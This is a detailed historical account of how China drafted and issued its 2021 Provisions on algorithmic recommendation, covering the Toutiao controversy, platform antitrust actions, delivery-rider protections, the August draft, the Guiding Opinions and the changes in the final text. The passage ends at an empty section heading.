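# Drafting and issuance of China's Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions, 2021 to 2022

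## Why regulators turned to recommendation algorithms, 2016 to mid-2021

The Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations in Internet Information Services (the Provisions) are a binding Chinese rule on the algorithms that choose and rank online content, set prices and dispatch workers. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published a draft for comment on 27 August 2021. Four agencies issued the final text on 31 December 2021, and it took effect on 1 March 2022. Sheehan (2024) writes in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, a history of the rule for the Carnegie Endowment, that the rule's central aim was to govern how algorithms spread content online. Protections for delivery riders and shoppers were added as the rule was developed.

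A recommendation algorithm predicts what a user will want from what the user has done before. A Chinese article translated by CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes the usual method. A company holds thousands of facts, or features, about each person, such as age, city, phone model, purchases and articles read. In the simplest kind of model, the algorithm learns a weight for each feature from past behaviour and uses the weights to predict what the person will click or buy next. Engineers also derive new features from old ones. For example, they can use someone's phone model and purchases to label them a big spender, and such a label is called a user tag. The Provisions apply to five kinds of algorithm: generation or synthesis, personalised pushing, ranking and selection, search and filtering, and dispatch and decision-making. Dispatch algorithms decide which rider delivers which meal, so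 a rule that began with news feeds also affects delivery riders.

The CAC is both a party and a government body. It dates from 2014, and its core work has always been online content, though it has since taken on cybersecurity and data. The party raised the country's cyberspace authorities from a "leading group" to a commission shortly before DigiChina's *Xi Jinping's April 20 Speech* (2018) appeared. The CAC legislates through departmental rules, which ministries make on their own authority. These rules bind companies but rank below laws and the regulations of the State Council (the cabinet), and ministries can set only limited fines in them. The Provisions, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), are such a rule. Four agency heads signed the order that promulgated them and based it on the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

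### Toutiao and the missing editor

ByteDance, the company that later made TikTok, launched the news app Jinri Toutiao ("Today's Headlines") in 2012. Toutiao had no reporters or editors of its own. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, boasted in 2014 that no two users saw the same page (Qu and Shen, *Controlling hearts and minds*). By 2016 Toutiao was China's most popular news app.

In December 2016 Zhang gave a long interview to the business magazine Caijing. He said that a media company has to hold values and educate people, and that Toutiao did neither. Its purpose, in TechNode's (2017) translation, was to distribute information efficiently and satisfy users' demand for it. He also rejected the idea that Toutiao needed an editor-in-chief. Earlier that year Xi Jinping had told official media that their surname was "the party". Sheehan thinks Zhang probably believed that this demand did not apply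 to an algorithmic platform. On 23 December the *People's Daily*, the party's flagship newspaper, responded directly to Zhang in an editorial. Without naming Toutiao, it said that editors-in-chief were needed even more in an age of algorithms.

The attacks grew sharper in 2017. In a July commentary translated by China Media Project (2017), the *People's Daily* writer Lu Hong complained that news apps flooded the screen with related stories after a single click and gave readers no right to refuse. The newspaper's website followed with three articles, one a day from 18 to 20 September. The first blamed vulgar content on algorithms replacing editors. According to Laskai's *Arguing with Robots*, the writer, writing as Yu Sheng, objected that algorithms judged items only by whether they would grab attention. The second was about the "information cocoon", in which readers never meet an opposing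 view. The third accused Toutiao over copyright and ended by calling on the government to improve its regulations.

Some of this criticism was fair, since Toutiao carried dubious medical advertisements and a good deal of near-pornography. An employee of another algorithm-driven app told Sheehan that his team put more sexual content into the feed whenever monthly user numbers dipped. Zhang defended Toutiao's content on commercial grounds, telling investors that viewership fell steeply whenever the company tested more serious content about world affairs and science, according to Meng and Dai's *China's king of titillating content Jinri Toutiao issues apology*.

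Sheehan attributes the *People's Daily*'s repeated focus on the editor-in-chief to a concern about responsibility, since vulgarity alone does not explain it. Since 1949 the party had been able to find the person who decided to feature a story, even after private newspapers and then websites appeared. At Toutiao nobody made that decision, because the feed followed each reader's interests. Readers bored by official news soon stopped seeing it, which a friend of Laskai's named as the app's main attraction. Sheehan infers the party's motive from the editorials rather than from officials' testimony, but the inference is strong because the party's own newspaper made the same demand in both years.

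Regulators then began imposing sanctions. In December 2017 the CAC's Beijing branch summoned Toutiao's managers, and two days later the company replaced its default "Society" channel with one named after Xi's "New Era". In January 2018 Toutiao's senior algorithm architect explained the system at a public event on transparency, but this had little effect. The same month, Weibo, a social media platform, had to suspend its search rankings and trending lists, according to Caixin Global's *Four News Apps Removed Amid Tightening Content Crackdown* (2018). On 4 April the state broadcasting regulator ordered Toutiao and the video app Kuaishou to clean up and to stop registering new uploaders.

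Five days later, Android app stores removed four news apps on regulators' orders. AP reported that the removals would last three weeks for Toutiao, two for Phoenix News, one for NetEase News and three days for Tiantian Kuaibao. Apple's store kept all four. Sheehan attributes the order to the CAC, but South China Morning Post's *China removes four news apps from smartphone stores to tighten control* linked the removals to a crackdown by the "media watchdog", so more than one agency may have been involved. The broadcasting regulator then permanently closed Neihan Duanzi, a ByteDance joke app.

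Zhang apologised at about four in the morning on 11 April. He wrote that his company had put too much weight on technology and had not recognised that socialist core values must lead it, according to the China Media Project's translation. He promised more material from "authoritative", meaning party-controlled, media and a stronger editor-in-chief system, sixteen months after the position had been "no editor-in-chief". He also promised to increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000 (Hong Kong Free Press, 2018). Kuaishou went further on the technical side and promised to change its algorithms to recommend only content that complied with the law and social norms, according to Caixin Global.

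### From reprimands to rules

Punishing a company after the fact gave its rivals no standard to follow. The authorities also did not want to eliminate personalisation. Researchers for the Columbia Journalism Review interviewed 26 people at 19 Chinese news and technology organisations in 2019 and 2020, and found that state-sponsored outlets, too, relied on personalisation to hold their audiences' attention.

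To gain expertise, the CAC in early 2019 charged the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a body of companies, universities and state institutes, with setting up a committee on AI and online content. A think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the telecommunications regulator, led the work. According to Sheehan, who reconstructed the committee's first year from a slide deck, it took up recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and the automatic detection of illegal content. It drafted a pledge in which companies promised to protect users' data, respect users' right to choose, and spread a "positive and healthy" culture. It also wrote technical requirements for recommendation systems in news and finance, and by 2020 companies could have a news recommender evaluated and certified. The certificate did not give a company full legal protection, but it was useful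 as a sign of where regulation was heading and for marketing to government buyers.

Regulators issued two departmental rules in late 2019, before that work had matured. The first, in November, covered audio and video and followed an outcry over Zao, a face-swapping app that had topped Apple's Chinese download chart within days of its release in August. In a question-and-answer text, *国家互联网信息办公室有关负责人就《网络音视频信息服务管理规定》答记者问* (2019), an official of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) explained that providers must label synthetic footage, must not use it for fake news, and must carry out a security assessment before launching new services with "media attributes or social mobilization functions". The CAC had used a similar test in a 2018 document on security assessments, and the Provisions use it again as the criterion for which algorithms a company must report to the state.

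The December rule, on the "online information content ecosystem", applied much more directly to services like Toutiao. The CAC sorted content into positive (encouraged), negative (discouraged) and illegal (banned), and applied these categories to personalisation. Providers had to use their algorithms to "actively present" positive content, resist negative content and never show illegal content. They also had to intervene manually so that lists of hot topics and top searches, which Weibo had suspended the year before, displayed politically desirable material. The rule was imprecise, however. Platforms had to respect users' "right to make selections", for example, but the CAC did not define the right or specify a button, setting or deadline.

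The pandemic slowed work in the first half of 2020. On 7 December 2020, the party's Central Committee issued an outline for building a "rule-of-law-based society" by 2025. In the part on internet legislation, the Committee called for rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, identifies the outline as the first party policy document to do so. The CAC now had a mandate from the top of the party for a rule devoted to algorithms, and the draft appeared less than nine months later.

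### The campaign against the platforms

By December 2020 the leadership was also in open conflict with the country's largest internet companies, for reasons that went well beyond content. In October Jack Ma, the founder of the e-commerce company Alibaba, had criticised financial regulators in a speech. On 3 November the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, two days before trading was to begin. The share offering would have been the largest in history. Sheehan sees Toutiao's punishment as a smaller precursor to Ant's, because in both cases an entrepreneur had first defied the authorities in public.

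The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), the competition and consumer-protection authority, carried out much of the campaign that followed. It published draft antitrust guidelines for platforms a week after the Ant suspension, and the State Council's antitrust committee issued the final version on 7 February 2021. On 10 April SAMR fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion), or 4 percent of its 2019 domestic sales. It found that since 2015 Alibaba had forbidden merchants to open shops or join promotions on rival platforms, a practice known as "choose one of two", and had enforced the ban partly with data and algorithms. The same month, SAMR opened a similar case against Meituan, the largest food-delivery company. It fined Meituan 3.4 billion yuan, or 3 percent of its 2020 domestic sales, on 8 October 2021. That was after the CAC's draft, so the fine cannot have prompted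 the draft, but the investigation was already public while officials were writing it.

Shoppers also objected to a practice known in Chinese by a phrase that roughly means "using big data to fleece regulars". A platform knows what a returning customer has bought, how often they compare prices and which phone they use. If the data suggest that the customer will pay more, the platform can quote them a higher price than it shows a newcomer for the same room or ride, and the customer can't tell because they see only their own price. In January 2021 the China Consumers Association, a state-backed body, complained that companies were using algorithms to squeeze and bully consumers, and called for regulation. The February guidelines brought the practice under competition law. A dominant platform may be abusing its position if, without good reason, it sets different prices according to customers'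 ability to pay, preferences or habits. This rule didn't cover platforms without a dominant position, but the CAC's draft included an article on pricing that had no such threshold.

### The riders

China had about six million delivery riders in 2020, and two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, held 98 percent of the market. Their algorithms assigned orders, chose routes, and set delivery times and pay. Competition between the two companies steadily shortened the permitted times. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a long investigation, "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System", which drew on years of fieldwork by Chinese labour sociologists. Riders ran red lights and rode against traffic because they could not otherwise deliver on time. One rider told the magazine that he had seen another rider run a red light and be killed by a bus. The app offered him a new order as he rode on,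 and he did not stop because the order he was carrying was already late.

The article spread immediately. Ele.me responded with a button that let customers wait five minutes longer, and Meituan added eight minutes of "flexible" time. Critics pointed out that both changes shifted the burden to customers and left the algorithm unchanged. State media also criticized the companies, and one television anchor told them to treat riders as people, not machines.

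Official action came after ten months, on 7 July 2021, when the State Council called on delivery platforms to improve the algorithms behind orders and pay. Later that month SAMR and the CAC led seven agencies in issuing labour guidance on food delivery. Under its first provision, platforms were not to apply "the strictest algorithm" to riders, and should use a "moderate" one to set the number of orders and the time allowed for them. The agencies also wanted a minimum income for riders and wider insurance cover. The authorities still did not tolerate riders who organised themselves. Police had often detained strike leaders before the *Renwu* article, and they arrested a prominent organiser in early 2021, shortly after an Ele.me rider set himself on fire over unpaid wages. Sheehan regards it as standard practice for the authorities to arrest organisers while legislating on their complaints.

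### Who drove the rule

Sheehan argues from this history that Xi and his colleagues set priorities for China's AI rules rather than dictating their content, and that mid-level officials, scholars, journalists and company researchers do most of the shaping. His description of the CAC supports this. The agency knows censorship well but has limited expertise in the technical and legal detail of AI, so it may consult more than a hundred outsiders on a single rule, and it asks some of them to draft parts of it. Reporters at the time gave a simpler explanation. *China swoops on algorithms in latest tech clampdown* (Goh, 2021), a Reuters report from the day the draft came out, presented the draft as Beijing's latest move against the internet sector. Qu and Shen wrote about the scrutiny of algorithms in a series on the antitrust crackdown, under a headline that attributed the scrutiny to the party's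 wish to remain "boss".

Sheehan has much better evidence about the delivery riders, because advisers who took part in the drafting told him that the *Renwu* article and the outcry over it prompted the worker provisions. No other link between an event and a clause of the rule rests on such testimony. One passage in his paper lists these provisions among the additions to the final text, but the August draft already contained them, as he writes later on. Scholars' influence on the algorithm registry is less certain. The legal academic Liu Deliang called for a registry as early as 2016, after a student found a bogus medical treatment through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu and died. During the CAC's consultations, one expert pointed to New York City's directory of algorithms used by its agencies, but Sheehan says only that this example may have influenced the registry.

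The content provisions fit his thesis less well. On 25 January 2019 Xi addressed the Politburo at the offices of the *People's Daily*, with all seven members of its Standing Committee present. The full text, reprinted in Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *支书参阅* (2019), a bulletin for student party secretaries, includes an instruction to use "mainstream value orientation" to steer algorithms. The China Media Project explains that "mainstream" here means the party's priorities, not majority taste. The official English summary, Xinhua's *Xi stresses integrated media development* (2019), omits the instruction. It appears in a passage on how party media should use AI, so it was hardly an order to draft a regulation. Yet in the Provisions the CAC obliges every provider to uphold a mainstream value orientation, using the same Chinese words. This shared wording is weaker evidence of influence than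 an adviser's testimony, but stronger than a sequence of dates.

The December 2020 outline could reflect the CAC's initiative or the party leadership's. Sheehan calls it a success for the CAC's "policy entrepreneurship", meaning that the agency got the Central Committee to take up its topic. He cites no insider for this, and the leadership may not have needed much persuading, since it had heard Xi speak about algorithms two years earlier. The party's top leaders probably decided that algorithms must serve the party line, while the people in Sheehan's account decided most of the rule's other content.

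The evidence is thinnest on prices and competition. Sheehan wrote in a 2023 paper that the authorities added these provisions as they cracked down on the platforms during 2021, and in a later paper he called SAMR's involvement in the final text's antitrust article "likely". SAMR also released draft rules on unfair online competition on 17 August 2021, according to Xinhua's *China releases draft rules preventing unfair competition in internet sector* (2021). The CAC published its own draft ten days later. This evidence shows only timing, which fits SAMR pressing the CAC to act on prices as well as it fits the CAC, whose job includes monitoring online anger, responding to the consumer association's complaints by itself.

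## The August 2021 draft and the September Guiding Opinions

One of the CAC's more than a dozen bureaus leads the drafting of each rule. The agency does not name the lead bureau in the published text, but Sheehan infers it from which bureau receives comments on the draft. On that evidence, the Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law wrote the draft on recommendation algorithms. The choice of bureau matters because its head may bring a personal network of experts, and some heads rely more on lawyers and others on engineers. The agency sometimes sets up a formal group of experts to write the text and sometimes consults experts informally, and it does not always publish their names.

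The lead bureau sends its text to the CAC's other bureaus and then to other ministries. The CAC then publishes a draft for companies, scholars and citizens to comment on. After revising the text, it consults the ministries again and issues the final version, sometimes jointly with other agencies. Sheehan thinks the recommendation rule went through all these steps. If he is right, other ministries had already read the draft when the CAC published it under its name alone on 27 August 2021.

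The public had until 26 September to comment, a date also recorded in Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry, *Consultation closed on the Internet Information Service Algorithms Recommendation Management Regulations*. The CAC appears not to have published any of the comments, so outsiders cannot tell which companies responded, what they asked for, or whether any later change in wording was a concession to them. The known reactions are mostly articles by foreign specialists and remarks by analysts in Chinese state media.

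### Scope and enforcement

The draft had thirty articles, which Stanford's DigiChina project translated in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021). Article 2 listed the same five kinds of algorithm as the final rule. Toutiao uses personalised pushing, lists of trending topics use ranking and selection, and search engines use searching and filtering. The Diplomat said companies might use generative algorithms in games and virtual meetings. The list ended with "other such" technologies, so the CAC could add to it. To be covered, an algorithm also had to provide "information content" to users, a phrase that fits a news feed better than a system that calculates a rider's pay.

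Article 3 put the CAC and its provincial offices in charge of supervision and enforcement, and named no other agency. The CAC could punish some breaches itself, including misuse of user tags, neglect of trending lists and failure to file, but with fines of no more than 30,000 yuan (about $4,600). The draft set no penalty for breaches of the articles on mainstream values, minors, workers and prices. Article 28 left these to the CAC and "other relevant competent departments", which were to apply existing laws and rules. Any sanction for breaching the duties the CAC had written for delivery companies and online shops therefore depended on other legislation and often on other agencies.

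### Front pages and trending lists

Article 6 required every provider to uphold a mainstream value orientation and spread "positive energy", a party phrase for uplifting content that supports the official message. A duty this general is hard to check, but Article 11 was more practical. It required providers to set up ways for staff to intervene manually and to display mainstream content on opening screens, in trending searches, in selected topics and rankings, and in pop-up windows, where an official could check for it by opening the app.

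Rogier Creemers, a China scholar at Leiden University, was one of three specialists who contributed to DigiChina's *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021). He thought the draft's main novelty as a content rule was that it dealt with prominence, meaning what people see first among the things they are allowed to see. Observers of the Chinese internet already knew about censorship, which removes information, and propaganda, which the authorities produce. Creemers considered regulating prominence a natural step for the CAC, since there is now so much information online that selection matters far more than it used to. He called the draft the agency's first comprehensive effort to do so. The CAC had made a narrower attempt in its December 2019 content rule, which told platforms to arrange their trending lists by hand.

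Article 12 required providers to remove duplicate items, break up runs of similar ones, and make their ranking rules easier to understand. A Chinese legal commentary translated by CSIS treats the equivalent clause in the final text as a technical guard against information cocoons, which the *People's Daily* website had complained about in 2017.

Article 13 of the CAC's draft banned fake accounts, fake likes and the manipulation of search results and trending topics. Chinese state media linked this to a campaign then under way against celebrity fan clubs. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst quoted in Global Times' *China’s cyberspace regulator solicits public opinion on algorithm management* (2021), said more human intervention was required partly because some idol agencies were very good at using algorithms to create trending topics. Article 13 also barred providers from controlling trending searches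 to influence public opinion. But Article 11 required them to fill those same lists with approved content, which is compatible with Article 13 only if promoting official values does not count as influencing opinion.

Spandana Singh, an analyst at the Open Technology Institute in the United States, approved of much of the draft. In VentureBeat's *What we can learn from China's proposed AI regulations*, she wrote that her organisation had promoted many of the same principles, and she singled out the regular audits, notices to users and opt-outs. She objected to the state deciding which values a recommender system should serve. Her objection would still apply even if the user protections worked well, since a company could give its users every option in the draft and still have to put party-approved stories at the top of the page.

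### What a user of a short-video app could change

Douyin, ByteDance's short-video app for the Chinese market, uses an algorithm to choose each video for the person watching. Article 14 would have required the company to tell users this clearly and to publish the algorithm's basic principles, purpose and workings. Article 10 would have barred it from using illegal or harmful keywords as tags for users, or creating discriminatory or biased tags. Article 15 would have let users choose, change or delete their tags.

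Suppose Douyin tags an account with "cooking" because its user watched several cooking videos to the end, and the user later tires of recipes and deletes the tag. Helen Toner, then director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explained to DigiChina why this might change little. Explicit tags are only a small part of how Douyin ranks videos. The videos a person has watched and for how long, the accounts they follow and the links they click matter at least as much. Douyin would still have this data after the user deleted the tag, and nothing in Article 15 obliged the company to ignore it.

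Showing users the rest would not be easy either. TikTok, the international version of the app, already let people download their data, and Toner described the result as a spreadsheet with thousands of rows of video IDs and viewing times.

Article 15 had two further protections. A user who believed that an algorithm had a major influence on their rights and interests could demand an explanation and a remedy. Toner expected this to be hard to enforce because researchers still had only immature methods for explaining such systems, and Europeans had argued for years over whether their own data law contained a similar right. The Diplomat's article went into the mechanics. A recommender weighs several goals at once, using a very large number of inputs, and every click or skip feeds back into the next choice. Its engineers often cannot reproduce a particular recommendation, let alone explain it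 afterwards. (The article also complained that Article 9 demanded complete "feature databases", as if the CAC wanted a fixed list of everything a recommender uses. That is a misreading, since Article 9 was about databases for recognising illegal and harmful content.)

The remaining protection required providers either to offer a version that ignored personal characteristics or to let users turn recommendations off. Douyin could therefore have complied without an off switch, by offering a feed of generally popular videos that was still ranked by an algorithm. Toner thought that turning off personalisation was probably the only real control users would get, and that few would want it because the recommendations make the app enjoyable. The Diplomat also predicted this, and added that many people would not bother. Both were guessing about behaviour, but the guess is plausible for an app that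 people open to be shown things.

Article 8 could have affected Douyin more. It banned models that lead users into addiction or "high-value consumption", and required companies to review their algorithms regularly. Toner asked how this could fit with an app optimised to keep people watching. Adams, a privacy lawyer, pointed out in *China's draft algorithm regulations* that the CAC had defined neither addiction nor high-value consumption. A strict reading would make Douyin's basic design illegal, while a lenient one might only require the company to send reminders to take a break. The CAC was a little more specific about minors. Under Article 16, providers could not show them content that might lead them to copy dangerous behaviour, and had to develop modes suited to their age. Adams linked this to new national limits on the hours minors could spend playing games.

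### Prices, workers and the privacy law

China's legislature passed the Personal Information Protection Law on 20 August, one week before the CAC published the draft, and the law was to take effect on 1 November. Article 24 already contained two of the draft's best-known protections. According to the English text in Prighter's *Rules for Handling Personal Information*, anyone who uses personal information to make automated decisions must ensure that the results are fair, and must not set unreasonably different prices or other terms for different people. Anyone who uses such decisions for marketing or for pushing information must also offer an option not based on personal characteristics, or a convenient way to refuse.

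Article 18 of the draft repeated the law's pricing rule for companies that sell to consumers. It was slightly more concrete, because it named consumers' preferences and trading habits as grounds on which an algorithm must not discriminate. Neither Article 18 nor Article 24 of the law defined "unreasonable", so it was unclear whether, for example, a shop could offer a discount only to new customers. The opt-out in Article 15 of the draft was also close to the one in the law, but added that a provider must stop the service immediately when a user switches it off. Article 24 has nothing like the draft's right to edit tags.

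Since a departmental rule ranks below a law, the CAC was partly restating what companies would have to do anyway. The missing penalty for unfair pricing was also less serious than it looks, because Article 28 referred to existing laws, and Adams noted that the privacy law carries hefty fines. A company that used personal data to overcharge regular customers therefore risked a far larger fine under that law than the CAC could have imposed under the draft.

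Paul Triolo of the Paulson Institute, the third contributor to the DigiChina collection, explained the consumer articles as a response to a backlash. The large platforms, above all Alibaba and Tencent, had expanded into one business after another with little regulation. They competed so fiercely and treated customers so badly that regulators stepped in, partly to protect consumers. Officials had not considered recommendation algorithms when they were working out the Cybersecurity Law in 2016. Triolo also mentioned Xi's public signals that technology companies must benefit society as well as make profits.

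A survey partly supports Triolo's account. According to the legal commentary translated by CSIS, a research team at the Chinese media group Nandu reported in November 2020 that 73 percent of respondents opposed algorithmic price discrimination, but only 20 percent ranked it as their most important concern, compared with 50 percent for the misuse of personal data. The culture and tourism ministry had already banned the practice for online travel companies in August 2020. The CAC was therefore extending an existing policy to the whole internet, and public opinion was clearly on its side.

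Article 17, which covered workers and followed the outcry over delivery riders, was much vaguer. Platforms that dispatch workers had to "establish and perfect" their algorithms for allocating orders, calculating pay, and setting hours, rewards and penalties, and had to protect workers' rights. The CAC set no minimum delivery time and gave riders no say in the design. The July labour guidance was more specific and banned "the strictest algorithm".

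Creemers noted that the draft applied to internet information services, from social media to ride-hailing, and that the CAC did not intend it for algorithms used by government bodies. A person could use it to complain about Alibaba's pricing but not to challenge an algorithm run by a ministry or the police. In both the draft and the privacy law, Creemers saw the authorities strengthening people's position as consumers or employees while taking care not to create strong, enforceable rights against the state.

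### Grading and filing

In Article 19, the CAC gave itself the task of sorting providers into categories and grades. The criteria were a service's ability to shape opinion or mobilise people, the type of content, the number of users, the sensitivity of the data, and how much the algorithm interferes with users' behaviour. Creemers compared this to China's existing system of graded protection for important computer networks and to a similar approach in the Data Security Law. The CAC did not say how many grades there would be or what consequences each would carry.

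The filing duty was much more specific. It applied only to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", which the draft did not define. Under Article 20, a provider had ten working days from the start of a service to submit its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposed to make public. It had five working days to report any change. According to the Chinese text, it also had to cancel the filing thirty working days before closing the service; DigiChina's English translation reads "within 30 working days of ceasing".

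Under Article 21, officials had thirty working days to accept a complete filing, issue a number and publish the entry. If documents were missing, they had to refuse the filing and explain why within the same period. The provider then had to display the number on its website or app with a link to the public information (Article 22). The draft did not require the CAC's approval before launch, although Singh wrote that influential algorithms would need it. The filing deadline came after the service had started, and Article 21 only required officials to check that the documents were complete. Officials could still examine an algorithm, because Article 23 required the same providers to carry out a security assessment, and Article 24 required all providers to give inspectors technical help and data.

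Sheehan names two possible origins for the registry, Liu Deliang's 2016 proposal and New York City's directory of algorithms. Liu argued that without a registry neither the public nor regulators could know whether Baidu had altered its search results for money. In 2019 he told the newspaper *Legal Daily* that companies should have to disclose their algorithms to the public. New York's agencies compile their directory under an order from the mayor. One entry describes a model that assesses teachers by comparing their pupils' progress with a projection that accounts for poverty, disability and earlier results.

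The New York directory covers only public agencies and the Chinese registry covers companies, but both publish descriptions of how an algorithm works and what it is for. Liu's proposal is closer to the registry in its target, but Sheehan has no evidence that the drafters took the idea from him. Ordinary Chinese administrative practice may explain the registry better than either. Chinese authorities keep filing systems for construction projects, published books and the colour of cars. They had required non-commercial websites to register since the early years of the internet, and in 2019 the CAC created a filing system for blockchain services. An agency with that background hardly needed a foreign model to think of a registry, though the New York directory may have influenced what it chose to publish.

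### The Guiding Opinions

On 17 September, with nine days left for comments on the draft, nine party and government bodies signed a policy document on governing algorithms. The signatories were the CAC, the party's Central Propaganda Department, five ministries (education, science and technology, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security, and culture and tourism), SAMR and the broadcasting regulator. They published it on 29 September, three days after the comment period closed, so members of the public could not have taken it into account in their comments. Xinhua's *China to tighten regulation of algorithms related to internet information services* (2021) and Shen and Qu's *China draws up plan to bring algorithms under state control* both date the release to that day.

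The nine signatories addressed the document to their own local offices throughout the country. According to DigiChina's translation, *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (2021), they aimed to build a comprehensive system for governing algorithms over about three years, or by roughly autumn 2024. They called for faster work on rules for managing algorithms, which should specify who and what they covered, what they required and who was liable. The CAC's draft was plainly the leading candidate for those rules. The other eight bodies, including the Propaganda Department, which outranks most ministries on content, had now publicly endorsed the project.

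They planned three main kinds of supervision. Officials were to monitor algorithms daily, including how companies used data and how algorithms affected the spread of information online, markets and people's behaviour. Specialist teams were to assess the algorithms' mechanisms for design flaws and for risks to ideology, fairness and ethics. The authorities were also to set up a filing system, decide which algorithms it should cover and help companies to file. The draft already provided for assessment and filing, but daily monitoring by the state went further, because the draft mostly required companies to check themselves.

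The Guiding Opinions also went further than the draft on transparency. The draft required companies to publish an algorithm's basic principles, purpose and workings. The nine bodies wanted officials to urge companies to disclose optimisation objectives and decision criteria as well. For a short-video feed, this could mean revealing whether the system is designed to maximise viewing time, which would tell users more than a list of their tags. The Guiding Opinions also made companies responsible for the results of their algorithms, which ruled out the defence Zhang Yiming had offered in 2016, that Toutiao merely matched people with what they wanted.

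The Guiding Opinions contained no penalties and could not have created any, although Xinhua reported that the authorities would severely punish violations. Under Article 3 of the Administrative Penalty Law, a penalty is invalid unless it is based on a law, a regulation or a rule. A guiding opinion is none of these, unlike a departmental rule. CECC, a US congressional commission, keeps a text of the law (*Administrative Penalty Law of the People's Republic of China*) that predates the 2021 revision, but the revision kept this principle. The legal commentary translated by CSIS likewise describes another 2021 guiding opinion, on literary criticism, as merely administrative guidance. In October 2021, therefore, a company that kept its optimisation objectives secret was going against official policy, but no agency could fine it under the Guiding Opinions alone.

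Policy documents of this kind can still influence later rules. The Chinese text of the Guiding Opinions told companies to set up ethics reviews of their technology, an instruction that DigiChina's English version omits but Xinhua's report includes. The August draft had no such requirement. The drafters added it to the final Provisions after the comment period began, as the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) confirms in its March 2022 commentary, *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*. They may have taken it from the Guiding Opinions, although the CAC worked on both documents in autumn 2021 and could have had the idea before the other eight bodies signed the Opinions.

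## How the final text differed and which agencies issued it

The CAC adopted the Provisions at an office meeting on 16 November 2021, just over seven weeks after the comment period closed. MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security (MPS, the police ministry) and SAMR also agreed to the text, though the published order gives no date for this. The heads of the four agencies signed it on 31 December as Order No. 9: Zhuang Rongwen for the CAC, Xiao Yaqing for MIIT, Zhao Kezhi for the MPS and Zhang Gong for SAMR. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Internet Information Service Algorithm Recommendation Management Regulations* (2022), the agency's web page for the rule, is time-stamped 10:02 on 4 January 2022. Companies then had eight weeks to prepare before the rule took effect on 1 March.

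The last article of the August draft gave 2021 as the year of entry into force and left the month and day blank, so the CAC had apparently hoped to finish sooner. The second round of consultation with the ministries, which Sheehan describes, may explain the delay. Most of this process takes place in private, and no version from between August and December appears to be public. Outsiders can therefore see what changed, but they can seldom tell who requested a change or whether the request came before or after the November meeting.

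### The four agencies

The draft reserved supervision and enforcement for the CAC and its provincial offices. Article 3 of the final text makes the CAC responsible for "overall coordination", while the telecommunications, police and market authorities supervise algorithms within their existing duties. The same division applies locally.

The drafters did not assign particular articles to particular agencies, but the agencies' usual responsibilities suggest which would handle what. MIIT regulates telecommunications, and its predecessor set up the first registers of Chinese websites. The MPS handles public-order offences and crimes, both of which Article 31 covers. SAMR is responsible for consumer protection and competition, and had fined Alibaba and Meituan earlier in the year.

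The CAC shares some control with the other three agencies. All four must set up the system for grading algorithms, and under Article 34 they interpret the Provisions jointly. But the CAC kept the algorithm registry, and only it and its provincial offices accept filings and issue numbers. *China Electronics News*, an industry newspaper, attributed the rule to "MIIT and three other departments", which wrongly suggests that MIIT was in charge. The same four agencies launched a joint campaign against algorithm abuses almost three years later, according to TechNode's *Chinese authorities issue notice to regulate online platform algorithms* (2024).

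Five of the nine bodies behind the Guiding Opinions did not sign the Provisions: the Central Propaganda Department, the education ministry, the science and technology ministry, the culture and tourism ministry, and the broadcasting regulator. The Propaganda Department's absence is easy to explain, because it is a party body and government ministries make departmental rules. The CAC is both a party and a government body, and it signed under its government name. The other four could have signed. The culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator had co-signed the CAC's audio and video rule in November 2019, as Sheehan notes. The four may have seen little need to sign, since Article 3 also refers to "other relevant departments" and the broadcasting regulator had closed ByteDance's joke app in 2018 without any rule on algorithms.

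### From thirty articles to thirty-five

The drafters added five articles, on news (Article 13), competition (15), older users (19), reports to the authorities (30) and interpretation (34). *China Electronics News* concluded that the final text largely kept the draft's structure and content. The general design did stay largely the same, but several small edits changed companies' obligations to their users. The table compares the two Chinese texts.

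| Draft article | Final article | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Algorithms covered if they provide "information", no longer "information content" |
| 3 | 3 | CAC coordinates; MIIT, MPS and SAMR share supervision |
| 6 | 6 | Mainstream-values duty identical; new duty to curb harmful information |
| 7 | 7 | Ethics review and anti-fraud systems added |
| 10 | 10 | Ban on discriminatory or biased tags deleted |
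| 12 | 12 | Removing duplicates and explaining rankings "encouraged", no longer compulsory |
| None | 13 | News licence required; synthetic fake news banned |
| 13 | 14 and 15 | Self-preferencing and traffic hijacking deleted; separate article on competition |
| 15 | 17 | Editing of tags deleted; right to demand an explanation becomes a provider's duty |
| None | 19 | Protections for older users |
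| 17 | 20 | Workers' pay, rest and holidays named |
| 23 | 28 | Six-month minimum for keeping logs deleted |

The sentence in Article 6 that obliges providers to uphold a mainstream value orientation and spread positive energy is identical in the August 2021 draft and the final text. The drafters gave official values slightly more prominence in Article 1, which lists the rule's purposes. There, "socialist core values" moved from last in the draft to second in the final text, ahead of national security and citizens' rights.

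The final Article 2 replaced the draft's "information content" with "information". This small change settles a doubt about scope, because a delivery time or a rider's next order is plainly information but is hard to describe as "information content". The definition now better suits the articles on workers and prices, which had seemed out of place in a rule about content. The drafters also removed "content" from Articles 10, 11 and 18, so the deletion was probably deliberate, but they published no reason for it.

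### News, fraud and ethics

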